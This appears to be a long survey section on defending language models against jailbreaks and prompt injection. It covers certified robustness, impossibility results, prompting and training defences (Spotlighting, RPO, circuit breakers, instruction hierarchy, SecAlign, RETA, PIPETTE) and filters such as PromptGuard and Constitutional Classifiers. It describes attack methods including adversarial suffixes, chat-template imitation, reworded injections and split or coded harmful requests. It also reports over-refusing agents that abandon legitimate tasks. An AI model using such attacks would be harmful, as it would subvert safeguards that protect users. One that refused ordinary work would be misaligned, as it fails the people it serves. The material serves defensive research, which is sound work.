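GCG suffixes usually have 20 tokens, three times the larger radius. In Robey and colleagues' prompts for Llama-2, the harmful request itself averaged 73 characters, about a dozen words. Rewording the request may replace nearly all of those words, and a template can add hundreds more.

Better mathematics can't close the whole gap, because long edits can change the right answer. Chen and colleagues give the example of adding a suffix to a harmful request that tells the model to refuse and explain the danger. The suffix arguably makes the request harmless, so an accurate detector should change its classification. Erase-and-check can certify 20-token suffixes only because it would still reject the request with this suffix attached.

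Other recent certificates cover different sets of perturbations. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies text classification against replacing words with synonyms, so it does not cover templates or most rewordings. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies only the image in a prompt that combines image and text, and leaves a general certificate for text to future work. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) covers limited discrete and continuous changes together, and calls existing certified defences limited.

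### The impossibility argument of Wolf and colleagues

Some researchers have instead tried to prove that complete robustness is impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and make three assumptions about a model's distribution over text, P:

- **Mixture.** P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊, where P₋ is a badly behaved component with a weight α above zero.
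- **Persistent bad behaviour.** After any prompt at all, the average score of P₋ is at most γ, a negative number.
- **Distinguishability.** In text sampled from P₋, each new sentence is more likely under P₋ than under P₊. The logarithm of the ratio averages more than β, however long the text already is.

A prompt s changes the weights of the two components by Bayes' rule:

new odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

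Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies these odds by roughly e^β, so a long enough prompt makes P₋ dominate. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

For example, with α = 2 × 10⁻⁹, β = 10 and ε = 0.1, three sentences are enough. Safety training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer would add less than one sentence. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour raises the required length in proportion to its own length. Choosing the best of n replies adds only log(n)/β.

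Whether real models meet the theorem's assumptions is uncertain. The theorem relies heavily on a component that behaves badly after every prompt. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but not necessarily one with such a component. Suppose a model had at least an even chance of returning to good behaviour after each sentence, whatever came before. The probability of n bad sentences in a row would then be at most 2⁻ⁿ. The weight α of a component that always behaves badly could be no larger than this for any n, so α would have to be zero. Qi and colleagues aimed for this kind of recovery when they trained a model to break off a harmful answer.

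Wolf and colleagues could not extract components from a real model, so they used substitutes. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-13B-Chat to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it and gave these to the original model. Within a few sentences, the original's behaviour moved towards the copy's, close to the three sentences they had estimated from the theory. This supports the mechanism for one family of models and for traits such as disagreeableness, but it doesn't show that the assumptions hold for dangerous instructions. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence of the reply, whereas a harmful answer usually needs many.

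### Limits on filters and wrappers

Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies to a model on its own, without a separate filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that no filter much faster than the model can always catch harmful prompts. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. An attacker hides the harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist and constructs a model that will solve them. It doesn't rule out a filter that uses as much computation as the model.

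*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If the space of prompts is connected, a continuous wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged must also leave unchanged at least one prompt on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Under a further condition, a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting. Real prompts are discrete, so the proof extends observations of them to a continuous space, where the point on the boundary may not correspond to any text. The result doesn't apply to systems that may reject a prompt, or to guarantees that hold whatever the model outputs because developers have restricted an agent's actions.

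## Can prompts or training teach a model to resist jailbreaks and injections?

Certificates cover edits of a few tokens, far fewer than a typical jailbreak template contains. Against longer edits, developers add text to the model's input or change its weights with further training, without a proof that either will work. Both can bring the success rate of familiar attacks close to zero. But most published defences fail when an attacker revises the text to get around them, and some make the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

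### Marked text and repeated requests

Spotlighting, which Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft proposed in 2024, changes how an application presents outside text to the model. The application can put delimiters around the text, insert a marker character between its words, or encode it, for example in Base64. The system prompt explains the marking and tells the model never to obey marked text. Markers between words are harder to evade than delimiters, because an attacker can't escape the marking by writing a fake closing delimiter. Encoding separates the text most clearly, but only capable models can read it reliably. Hines and colleagues reported that Spotlighting reduced attack success on OpenAI's GPT models from over 50% to below 2%.

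In prompt sandwiching, an even simpler defense, the application repeats the user's request after each tool output so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user.

Spotlighting and sandwiching do not change the model, so it still has to follow the added instructions and ignore the injected ones. The adaptive search of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Spotlighting on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 99% of cases and against sandwiching in 95%. Some fixed attacks also get through. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatInject, which imitates the markers of the chat template, on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. The attack succeeded in 46.2% of AgentDojo cases without a defence, 45.7% with Spotlighting and 17.4% with sandwiching.

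### Defensive prompts found by search

A developer can also have a program search for the defensive text. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, look for a suffix p of 20 tokens that the application adds after the user's message. Their method, RPO, works like GCG in reverse and chooses tokens that make a refusal likely:

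minimise over p: −log P(y⁺ | x̃ ⊕ p), where x̃ is the x′ in A(x) that maximises P(y⁻ | x′ ⊕ p)

Here y⁺ is a refusal, y⁻ is a harmful answer, and A(x) contains jailbroken versions of the request x. The search used 25 harmful requests and three sources of jailbreaks, namely GCG, PAIR and a set of handwritten prompts. Every 50 steps, the program computed new GCG and PAIR prompts against the current suffix and selected the most effective jailbreak. Between these updates it replaced tokens of the suffix to make refusals more likely. The search ran for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B, and Zhou and colleagues then used the finished suffix on other models too. These are the attack success rates without and with it:

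| Test | Vicuna-13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR, JailbreakBench | 82% → 16% | 50% → 6% |
| GCG, JailbreakBench | 58% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Handwritten prompts, JailbreakBench | 79% → 70% | 0% → 0% |
| PAIR, HarmBench | 50.3% → 32.5% | 33.8% → 31.2% |
| TAP, HarmBench | 53.6% → 37.2% | 37.6% → 35.8% |
| Average of six attacks, HarmBench | 48.0% → 29.6% | 19.2% → 15.7% |

On GPT-4, the suffix nearly eliminated PAIR's successes in JailbreakBench but hardly affected them in HarmBench, although the search for the suffix had included PAIR. HarmBench has kinds of request that the search did not cover, such as requests for copyrighted text. The benchmarks also used different judges. JailbreakBench's was Llama Guard, which missed most harmful answers in Chao and colleagues' comparison of judges. The HarmBench results are therefore probably the better guide.

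Zhou and colleagues also tested attacks optimised against RPO's finished suffix. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose only from 16% to 20%, and GCG's from 0% to 1%. Nasr and colleagues later broke RPO in 98% of cases, so a weak adaptive test can be almost as misleading as a static one.

According to the method's theoretical analysis, the protection may shrink when a new attack is stronger than those used in the search. However, the bound as printed grows with the probability that the new attack is stronger, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

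The suffix adds little to the cost of a reply but lowers its quality somewhat. On MT-Bench, Vicuna's score fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-4's from 9.32 to 9.20. Zhou and colleagues saw no unnecessary refusals, but the models sometimes mentioned the suffix in their answers, mainly when the request was short. The researchers therefore advise developers to add it only to longer requests.

### Circuit breakers

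Refusal training mostly affects how an answer begins. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead change the activations that occur while a model produces harmful text. They train on two sets of examples. One contains harmful requests with harmful answers (x_h), and the other contains ordinary conversations (x_r). If h₀ stands for the original model's activations and h for those of the model in training, the loss is

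L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h₀(x_h), h(x_h))) + c₂ · ‖h₀(x_r) − h(x_r)‖₂

The first term falls to zero once the new activations on harmful text are perpendicular to the old ones. The second term keeps activations on ordinary text unchanged. c₁ falls and c₂ rises over time, so training shifts from disrupting harmful output to preserving ordinary output.

A model trained this way may still start a harmful answer, but the answer usually breaks down into nonsense. The method doesn't depend on recognising the prompt, so it should help against new ones. Zou and colleagues reported that it lowered the average success rate of a range of attacks by about 87% on Mistral-7B and 90% on Llama-3-8B, with almost no loss on general benchmarks. But the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case. One likely reason is that the loss moves activations only for the harmful texts in the training set,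 and a prompt can lead the model to the same content through activations that training never altered.

### Reasoning about a written policy

Ordinary safety training shows a model which replies people prefer and leaves it to infer the rules. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI give a model the rules in writing and train it to reason about them before it answers. They build a training example like this:

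1. A model receives a request together with the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy. It reasons about how the policy applies and then answers.
2. A second model, which also has the policy, scores the result, and the researchers keep only the good ones.
3. They delete the policy from the input and fine-tune the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a judge model that can see the policy scores the answers. When deployed, the trained model does not see the policy text and has to recall the rules from training.

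Guan and colleagues found that this method made models more resistant to jailbreaks while reducing refusals of harmless requests, a combination that few other defences achieve. The improvement extended to kinds of request outside the training data. This is consistent with the method, because a rule about content applies however the request is worded, provided the model still recognises the content.

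Deliberative alignment wasn't among the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. It may have a weakness, however, because Ye and colleagues found that text imitating a model's own reasoning often got the model to comply. A safety policy also helps little against injected instructions that are harmless in themselves.

### The instruction hierarchy

To resist injections, a model has to learn whose instructions to follow. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the ranking of system, user and tool text. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the training target is the answer the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction. To teach the model to follow both when they are compatible, the researchers split a single request into parts, placed these at different levels and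 used the answer to the whole request as the target. Without these compatible examples, a model could learn to ignore all lower-ranked instructions.

The trained model resisted several kinds of attack that its training had not included. Later attacks still overcome the instruction hierarchy. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, and the attacker succeeded in 72% of cases against GPT-5 with the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b was also trained to follow the hierarchy, but in He and colleagues' tests for *PIPETTE*, five fixed attacks succeeded against it in an average of 47.3% of AgentDojo cases.

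### StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ, by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), gives an application separate channels for instructions and data. The application marks each channel with reserved tokens, and a filter deletes those tokens from the data, so an outsider can't forge the boundary. The model still reads both channels as one sequence, so it has to learn what the boundary means.

Take the user who wants a summary of a gardening club's web page, which also asks readers for a poem about tomatoes. A training example for this situation needs four parts:

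1. The user's instruction u, which is to summarise the page.
2. The page d, with another instruction s added to it, which asks for the poem. Developers can take s from any other example in an ordinary instruction dataset, so they need no real attacks.
3. A desired answer y⁺, the summary.
4. An undesired answer y⁻, the poem.

StruQ uses only the first three. It fine-tunes the model to make y⁺ likely when the input contains the injected instruction, and mixes in examples without an injection. SecAlign, which Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues introduced later in 2024, uses y⁻ as well. With x for the whole input, σ for the logistic function and π₀ for the model before this training, it minimises

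−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β · log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] )

This is direct preference optimisation. The loss falls as the summary becomes more likely relative to the poem than it was under π₀, and β controls how far the model may move from π₀. StruQ's loss doesn't include the poem, so the poem can remain fairly likely even as the summary becomes more likely.

Meta SecAlign applies the same training to larger Llama models and gives untrusted data its own message role. SecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, even when they were more sophisticated than those used in training. Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ and in 96% of cases against Meta SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model.

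The rotated embeddings of *ASIDE* mark the boundary in the vectors themselves. The rotation is by 90 degrees, which for a pair of coordinates means

(v₁, v₂) → (−v₂, v₁)

The new vector has the same length as the old one and is perpendicular to it, since −v₁v₂ + v₂v₁ = 0. Because the application rotates every data token, the mark doesn't fade as a passage gets longer, and no text that an attacker writes can remove it. The model needs fine-tuning to work with the rotated vectors. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor the *PIPETTE* study attacked *ASIDE* adaptively.

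### The same defences under static and adaptive attack

He, Wang and colleagues, who also wrote *PIPETTE*, had already compared seven defences under static and adaptive attacks in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026). They took the success rate of the most successful attack on each defence and averaged these rates across the defences. With adaptive attacks instead of static ones, the average rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

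The two figures come from different test cases. The static attacks ran on 420 AgentDojo cases, while the adaptive attacks, which take far more resources, ran on 40 cases where simple attacks had already succeeded against the undefended model. Some of the increase may therefore come from selecting cases this way.

The table gives each defence's results on Qwen3-4B, averaged over all the attacks. It includes RETA, the method the study proposes. The two middle columns show how often the agent completed the user's task under adaptive attack and without an attack.

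| Defence | Static ASR | User's task done, adaptive attack | User's task done, no attack | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 62.1% | 57.7% | 28.3% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 65.0% | 60.8% | 16.3% |
| Meta SecAlign | 3.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 2.9% |

The average attack success rate was about the same under static and adaptive attacks for the undefended model and the two prompting methods. Under adaptive attacks, Meta SecAlign's average more than tripled, and the average for PIGuard, a filter, rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, slightly above the rate without a defence. The defences that did best against static attacks therefore weakened the most against adaptive ones, as one would expect if they had learned to recognise particular attacks.

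These adaptive attacks also succeeded far less often than those of Nasr and colleagues, probably in part because a small model that follows an injected instruction often fails to complete the task.

He and colleagues attribute the failures to most defences in effect checking whether a tool output looks like an injection, when the attacker controls how it looks. For instance, an attacker can reword a command as a remark about what a meeting decided and still get the agent to act on it. The attacker can't change the user's request, so RETA trains the agent to compare its planned actions with that request.

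### RETA: reasoning about the user's task

RETA adapts the idea of reasoning about a policy, with the user's task in place of the policy. Before each tool call, the agent writes out two checks. The first identifies anything in the latest tool output that tries to redirect it. The second asks whether the planned call follows from what the user requested. To build the first training examples, the researchers

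1. run simple fixed attacks on an undefended agent,
2. keep the runs in which it completed both the attacker's task and the user's,
3. have the same model rewrite each run so that it contains the two checks, rejects the injection and still completes the user's task, and
4. fine-tune the model on the rewritten runs.

The stage before reinforcement learning uses runs in which the user's task succeeded, so that the agent doesn't learn to refuse everything. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent separately for not completing the attacker's task, for completing the user's task, and for reasoning that passes both checks according to a judge model. Another model generates the attacks in this stage and earns a reward for successful injections, plus an extra reward for strategies it hasn't used before.

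Adaptive attacks succeeded against RETA in seven of 240 attempts (an average of 2.9%), compared with 30 successes against Meta SecAlign. The strongest attack, a genetic search, succeeded against RETA in three of 40 cases (7.5%), compared with 57.5% against the undefended model.

Both the varied attacks and the reasoning made the model more robust. The genetic search succeeded in 50% of cases when the model was trained with reinforcement learning on fixed attacks alone. Training on the generated attacks reduced the success rate to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning checks and separate rewards reduced it to 7.5%.

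The main drawback is that the agent completed fewer of the users' tasks under adaptive attack, 55.8% compared with 69.2% with Meta SecAlign. Without an attack, it completed almost as many tasks as before. In the failures the researchers inspected, the agent often treated all outside data as unsafe, including details it needed for the user's task. It also sometimes described an injection correctly and then made the harmful tool call. The judge scored the reasoning and the benchmark scored the outcome, but no reward depended on whether each action followed from the reasoning before it.

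The written checks also make replies longer and slower, mainly on tasks that already need many tokens. Training took up to 250 steps for the attacker and another 250 for the agent, with many calls to judge models.

### When more attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often train an agent on every successful injection that an automated attacker can find. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported in November that agents retrained on a larger collection of these injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests than agents trained on a smaller collection.

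*PIPETTE* tested two published attackers, RL-Hammer (from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*) and PISmith, on 560 cases from AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with different tasks. Both attackers are language models trained with reinforcement learning to produce successful injections. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.8% of the cases and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.4% and collected 4,282.

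The researchers then trained agents on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by fine-tuning on correct runs. They tested the agents on 40 AgentDojo cases with three attacks absent from training. Each cell gives the success rate of the most effective of these attacks, with the number of cases in brackets. The last column is for PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
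|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) | 2.5% (1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) | 10.0% (4) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) | 5.0% (2) |

Only one of the three results behind the headline shows a large difference. The other two are differences of only one and two cases, and both are on Llama, where the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). On Qwen, where the sizes clearly differed, the larger collection gave a much weaker defence with one training method and a slightly stronger one with the other. The large difference may arise partly because the Qwen agent trained on RL-Hammer's attacks, which resisted more injections, did less overall. It completed 54.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60.8% for the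 agent trained on PISmith's attacks.

The experiment shows that an attacker's success rate in training is a poor predictor of how well the resulting defence works. It doesn't establish that more attacks are harmful in themselves, since PIPETTE's collections were the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen and 2,112 for Llama, and gave the best defence in every row.

### Measuring the variety of attacks

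He and colleagues think repetition explains much of the difference. Once an attacking model finds something that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns the same reward for using it again on the next task. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have mechanisms to encourage variety, but these respond to wording, so an attacker can satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* itself reports that attackers exploit diversity rewards in this way.

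PIPETTE therefore compares strategies, meaning the ways in which injections divert an agent:

1. A language model describes how each successful injection works, without details such as account numbers.
2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector. Together these vectors form a matrix X.
3. A program finds a dictionary D of recurring strategies, such that a combination of a few of them approximates each description. It minimises ½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁, where Γ holds the weights and the second term keeps most of them at zero.
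4. For a new injection, the program picks the closest strategies in the dictionary. A language model then grades how fully they explain the injection, and the program converts the grade to an explainability score (ES) from 0 to 1.

A score near 1 means that the injection repeats known strategies, and a score near 0 means that it does something new. During training, PIPETTE's attacker gets the additional reward

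r = success × (1 − ES)

where success is 1 or 0. The program rebuilds the dictionary at intervals, so a strategy that was new at first soon stops earning the bonus.

The same score can measure how well a whole collection prepares an agent for unfamiliar attacks. For ChatInject, which none of the collections included, the score of RL-Hammer's Qwen collection leveled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after early training, while PIPETTE's rose to about 0.60. On Llama, PIPETTE's score rose to 0.77, compared with 0.35 for RL-Hammer.

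This agrees with the results of MixAT and DAT, where training on a wider range of prompts helped against jailbreaks. The evidence is still indirect, though. Nobody has checked the language model's grades against human judgement, and ChatInject is only one kind of attack. PIPETTE's collections also differed from the others in size and sampling method. He et al. acknowledge that they haven't shown lack of variety to be the only cause.

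### PIPETTE's results

The complete method combines these attacks with the two reasoning checks from RETA and a reward for individual tokens. While the agent acts on a page that contains an injection, the program computes how likely each token y would have been under two added instructions, one to ignore the injection and one to obey it:

r(y) = log[ P(y | ignore) / P(y | obey) ]

A positive value counts in the token's favour and a negative one against it. A reward for the whole run can't show where the agent went wrong, because an agent that obeys the attacker and one that merely gives up both receive zero.

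The next table compares PIPETTE with other trained defences under two adaptive searches. SecOPD trains a model given data containing an injection to behave like a copy given the same data without the injection.

| Model and defence | TAP | Genetic search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 7.5% | 17.5% | 40.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% | 29.9% |
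| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.0% | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 40.0% | 70.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, instruction hierarchy only | 50.0% | 92.5% | 50.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b, PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% | 49.5% |

The improvement on gpt-oss-20b is the strongest evidence for the defence, because the genetic search succeeded in nearly every case before the training. Llama was hard to hijack from the start, so its low hijacking rates are weaker evidence.

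An attacker with more resources would probably do better. The searches made about 250 attempts per case, using a rewriting model of only 4 billion parameters. They adapted to the agent's behaviour, but their standard prompts included no instructions about how PIPETTE works. Someone who knew about the two checks could try to disguise an injection as a necessary step in the user's task, or imitate the reasoning the agent normally writes. He and colleagues also trained the agent only once against attacks on the original model, so they did not correct any new weaknesses the training introduced.

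### Refusals and unfinished tasks

With injections, over-refusal leaves tasks unfinished. An agent that stops whenever a page contains an instruction is safe from injections but often useless.

In the *PIPETTE* experiments, fine-tuning on correct runs reduced ordinary task completion the most. Llama completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before training, 15.5% after fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks, and 29.9% after reinforcement learning on the same attacks. Fine-tuning shows the agent a correct sequence of actions but gives no feedback when the agent departs from it, such as by abandoning the task. In two Qwen experiments, fine-tuning also led to a lower attack success rate than reinforcement learning, so a developer who looked only at attacks would have chosen the less useful agent.

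The token reward helped avoid this loss. On Qwen3-4B, after reinforcement learning with the reasoning checks but without the token reward, the agent completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks, slightly below the original 61.9%. With the token reward, it completed 65.0%, and ChatInject's success rate fell from 2.4% to 1.4%.

Estimates of how much a defense reduces a model's usefulness can vary even within one research group. Meta SecAlign lowered Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate on ordinary tasks by 2 points in the RETA study and by 10 points in *PIPETTE*.

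The share of users' tasks that an agent completes under attack can also be misleading, since an agent can do both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Under the genetic search, SecOPD's agent completed 92.5% of the users' tasks and PIPETTE's completed 90%, but SecOPD's agent also carried out the attacker's task six times as often as PIPETTE's.

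## Can filters and system design stop what the model lets through?

Defensive prompts and safety training leave the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead. Developers can also add protection outside the model. A filter checks the text that goes into the model or comes out of it, while ordinary software can limit what an agent can do. Most filters judge text, as the model does, so attackers can mislead them too. Software limits largely avoid this weakness, but they help only when the harm comes from an action the agent takes.

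### Small classifiers on inputs

An input filter is usually a small neural network that scores each message or tool output for signs of an attack. The application blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold. Meta's PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters, or 22 million in a smaller version, so it can run on an ordinary processor. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was trained to recognise only explicit tricks, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions or text that imitates a chat template. These tricks are repetitive, which makes them easier to detect. But a politely worded injection may use none of them, which makes it harder for the filter to detect.

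On Meta's private benchmark, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the larger version caught 97.5% of attacks in English and the smaller one 88.7%. The first PromptGuard caught only 21.2%. Yet its AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates two classes across all thresholds, was slightly higher than the new model's (0.987 versus 0.980). A high AUC is therefore a poor guide to how a filter performs at the strict thresholds needed in practice.

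Attackers who adapt do much better than these fixed tests suggest, as Nasr and colleagues showed for both PromptGuard and PIGuard, another small classifier.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, introduced PIGuard under an earlier name to reduce false alarms. They found that existing filters had learned to treat certain words as proof of an attack. For example, one filter flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in their code. To measure the problem, Li and Liu generated 339 harmless sentences, each containing one to three words that are more typical of attacks than of ordinary requests. All four open filters they tested flagged at least 40% of these sentences.

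To fix this, they gave the trained filter every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the filter flags shows a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged tokens and added them to a training set of about 77,000 examples. The resulting filter's accuracy averaged more than 83% across attacks, ordinary text and harmless text with trigger words.

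Even so, PIGuard nearly halved the share of tasks that a Gemini agent completed in tests by Nasr and colleagues, possibly because agents read many passages per task. If a filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless passage, an agent that reads 50 such passages has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one false alarm.

### The base-rate problem

False alarms also swamp the real ones when attacks are rare. Suppose that a service receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, and that its filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The alarms are then

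- 0.90 × 100 = 90 attacks, and
- 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless messages.

Of 10,089 alarms, only 90 are real, or 0.9%. In general, if a share π of messages are attacks, t is the share of attacks the filter catches and f is the share of harmless messages it flags,

P(attack | alarm) = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Catching more attacks hardly changes the result, because a filter that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless messages.

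Whether this matters depends on what the service does with flagged messages. If it blocks them all, it blocks about 110 harmless messages for each attack it stops. That might be acceptable if an attack could kill people, but not if it would only produce an unwanted poem. The service could instead send flagged messages to a second, more expensive classifier. If the second classifier has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 100 false alarms and 81 real ones remain. The service now misses 19 attacks instead of 10, but nearly half of its alarms are real. But classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual gain would be smaller.

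### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers deal with one kind of jailbreak in a few dangerous fields. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wanted to stop *universal* jailbreaks, meaning methods that reliably get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field, such as chemical or biological weapons. They reason that someone without expertise would need correct help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. They build the classifiers as follows:

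1. People write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A model without refusal training generates requests and answers of every kind on the list.
3. Programs translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreak methods. A language model also writes new attacks.
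4. The researchers fine-tune one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The application stops the answer as soon as the score passes a threshold, so users can still read replies as the model writes them. To cover a new danger, developers can change the list and generate new training data.

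Sharma and colleagues tested two versions in different ways. People attacked an early prototype in a competition with rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), trying to find a single method that would get answers to ten questions. No method in the 113 reports got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, though nine reached that level on more than six questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical use.

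The improved version had much smaller drawbacks. On a set of automated jailbreaks about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points (19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled) and added 23.7% to the compute needed. Nobody held a competition to attack this version, and the thousands of hours of testing were done on the earlier one, which refused more ordinary requests.

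Most of the best attacks on the prototype exploited the scoring rather than the classifiers. Participants reworded a question until it looked harmless, or got very long answers that earned points by including a lot of material. One reported attack seemed to succeed completely, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Sharma and colleagues argue that partial success gives an attacker little. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a dangerous process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps is only 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an attacker can ask again, reuse a method that has worked or find a missing step elsewhere, so the real protection could be much weaker.

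### The 2026 successor

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the original design. The input classifier missed harmful requests that an attacker had split into innocent-looking pieces for the model to put together. The output classifier missed answers in code words that made sense only next to the request, because it never saw the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, respectively. Other tricks might reduce capability less.

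They replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. To make this cheaper, they let a simple classifier check all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's own activations. A probe for a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two:

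z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe and the separate classifier worked better together than either did alone on recorded jailbreaks. A second check helps more when it makes different mistakes from the first, and the probe and the classifier agreed less on how to rank the exchanges than two separate classifiers did.

A single high score is enough to stop an answer, so the researchers trained the probe on the average score of 16 consecutive tokens to keep one misleading word from causing a false alarm. They also gave more weight in training to the highest-scoring tokens. This lets the probe treat the harmless opening of an answer as harmless even if the answer becomes dangerous later.

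In the following table, a "high-risk" vulnerability is one that let an attacker get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. Compute use is relative to the earlier design.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
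| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

At its refusal rate, the final system would raise 500 alarms per million messages, compared with about 10,000 in the earlier example. About 5.5% of traffic went to the second stage. If the earlier design required around 24% more computation, as Sharma and colleagues' did, the final system requires less than 1% more.

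The final system clearly costs less to run, but the evidence that it is more robust is weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the earlier design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. No participant found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions at half the normal detail. But the same was true of the two-stage system until experts outside the competition found one, with considerable effort and automated tools. All of these results come from Anthropic's own researchers, and none of them measure robustness to jailbreaks on other subjects.

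### Tests hidden from the attacker

Some prompt injection filters check how a text affects a model rather than how it is worded. DataSentinel gives a separate detector model a secret word along with the untrusted text, and tells it to repeat the word and ignore the text. If the word is missing from the reply, the text has probably diverted the detector, and the application rejects the text. DataSentinel trains the detector to be easy to divert so that it reacts to injections that a normal model might resist.

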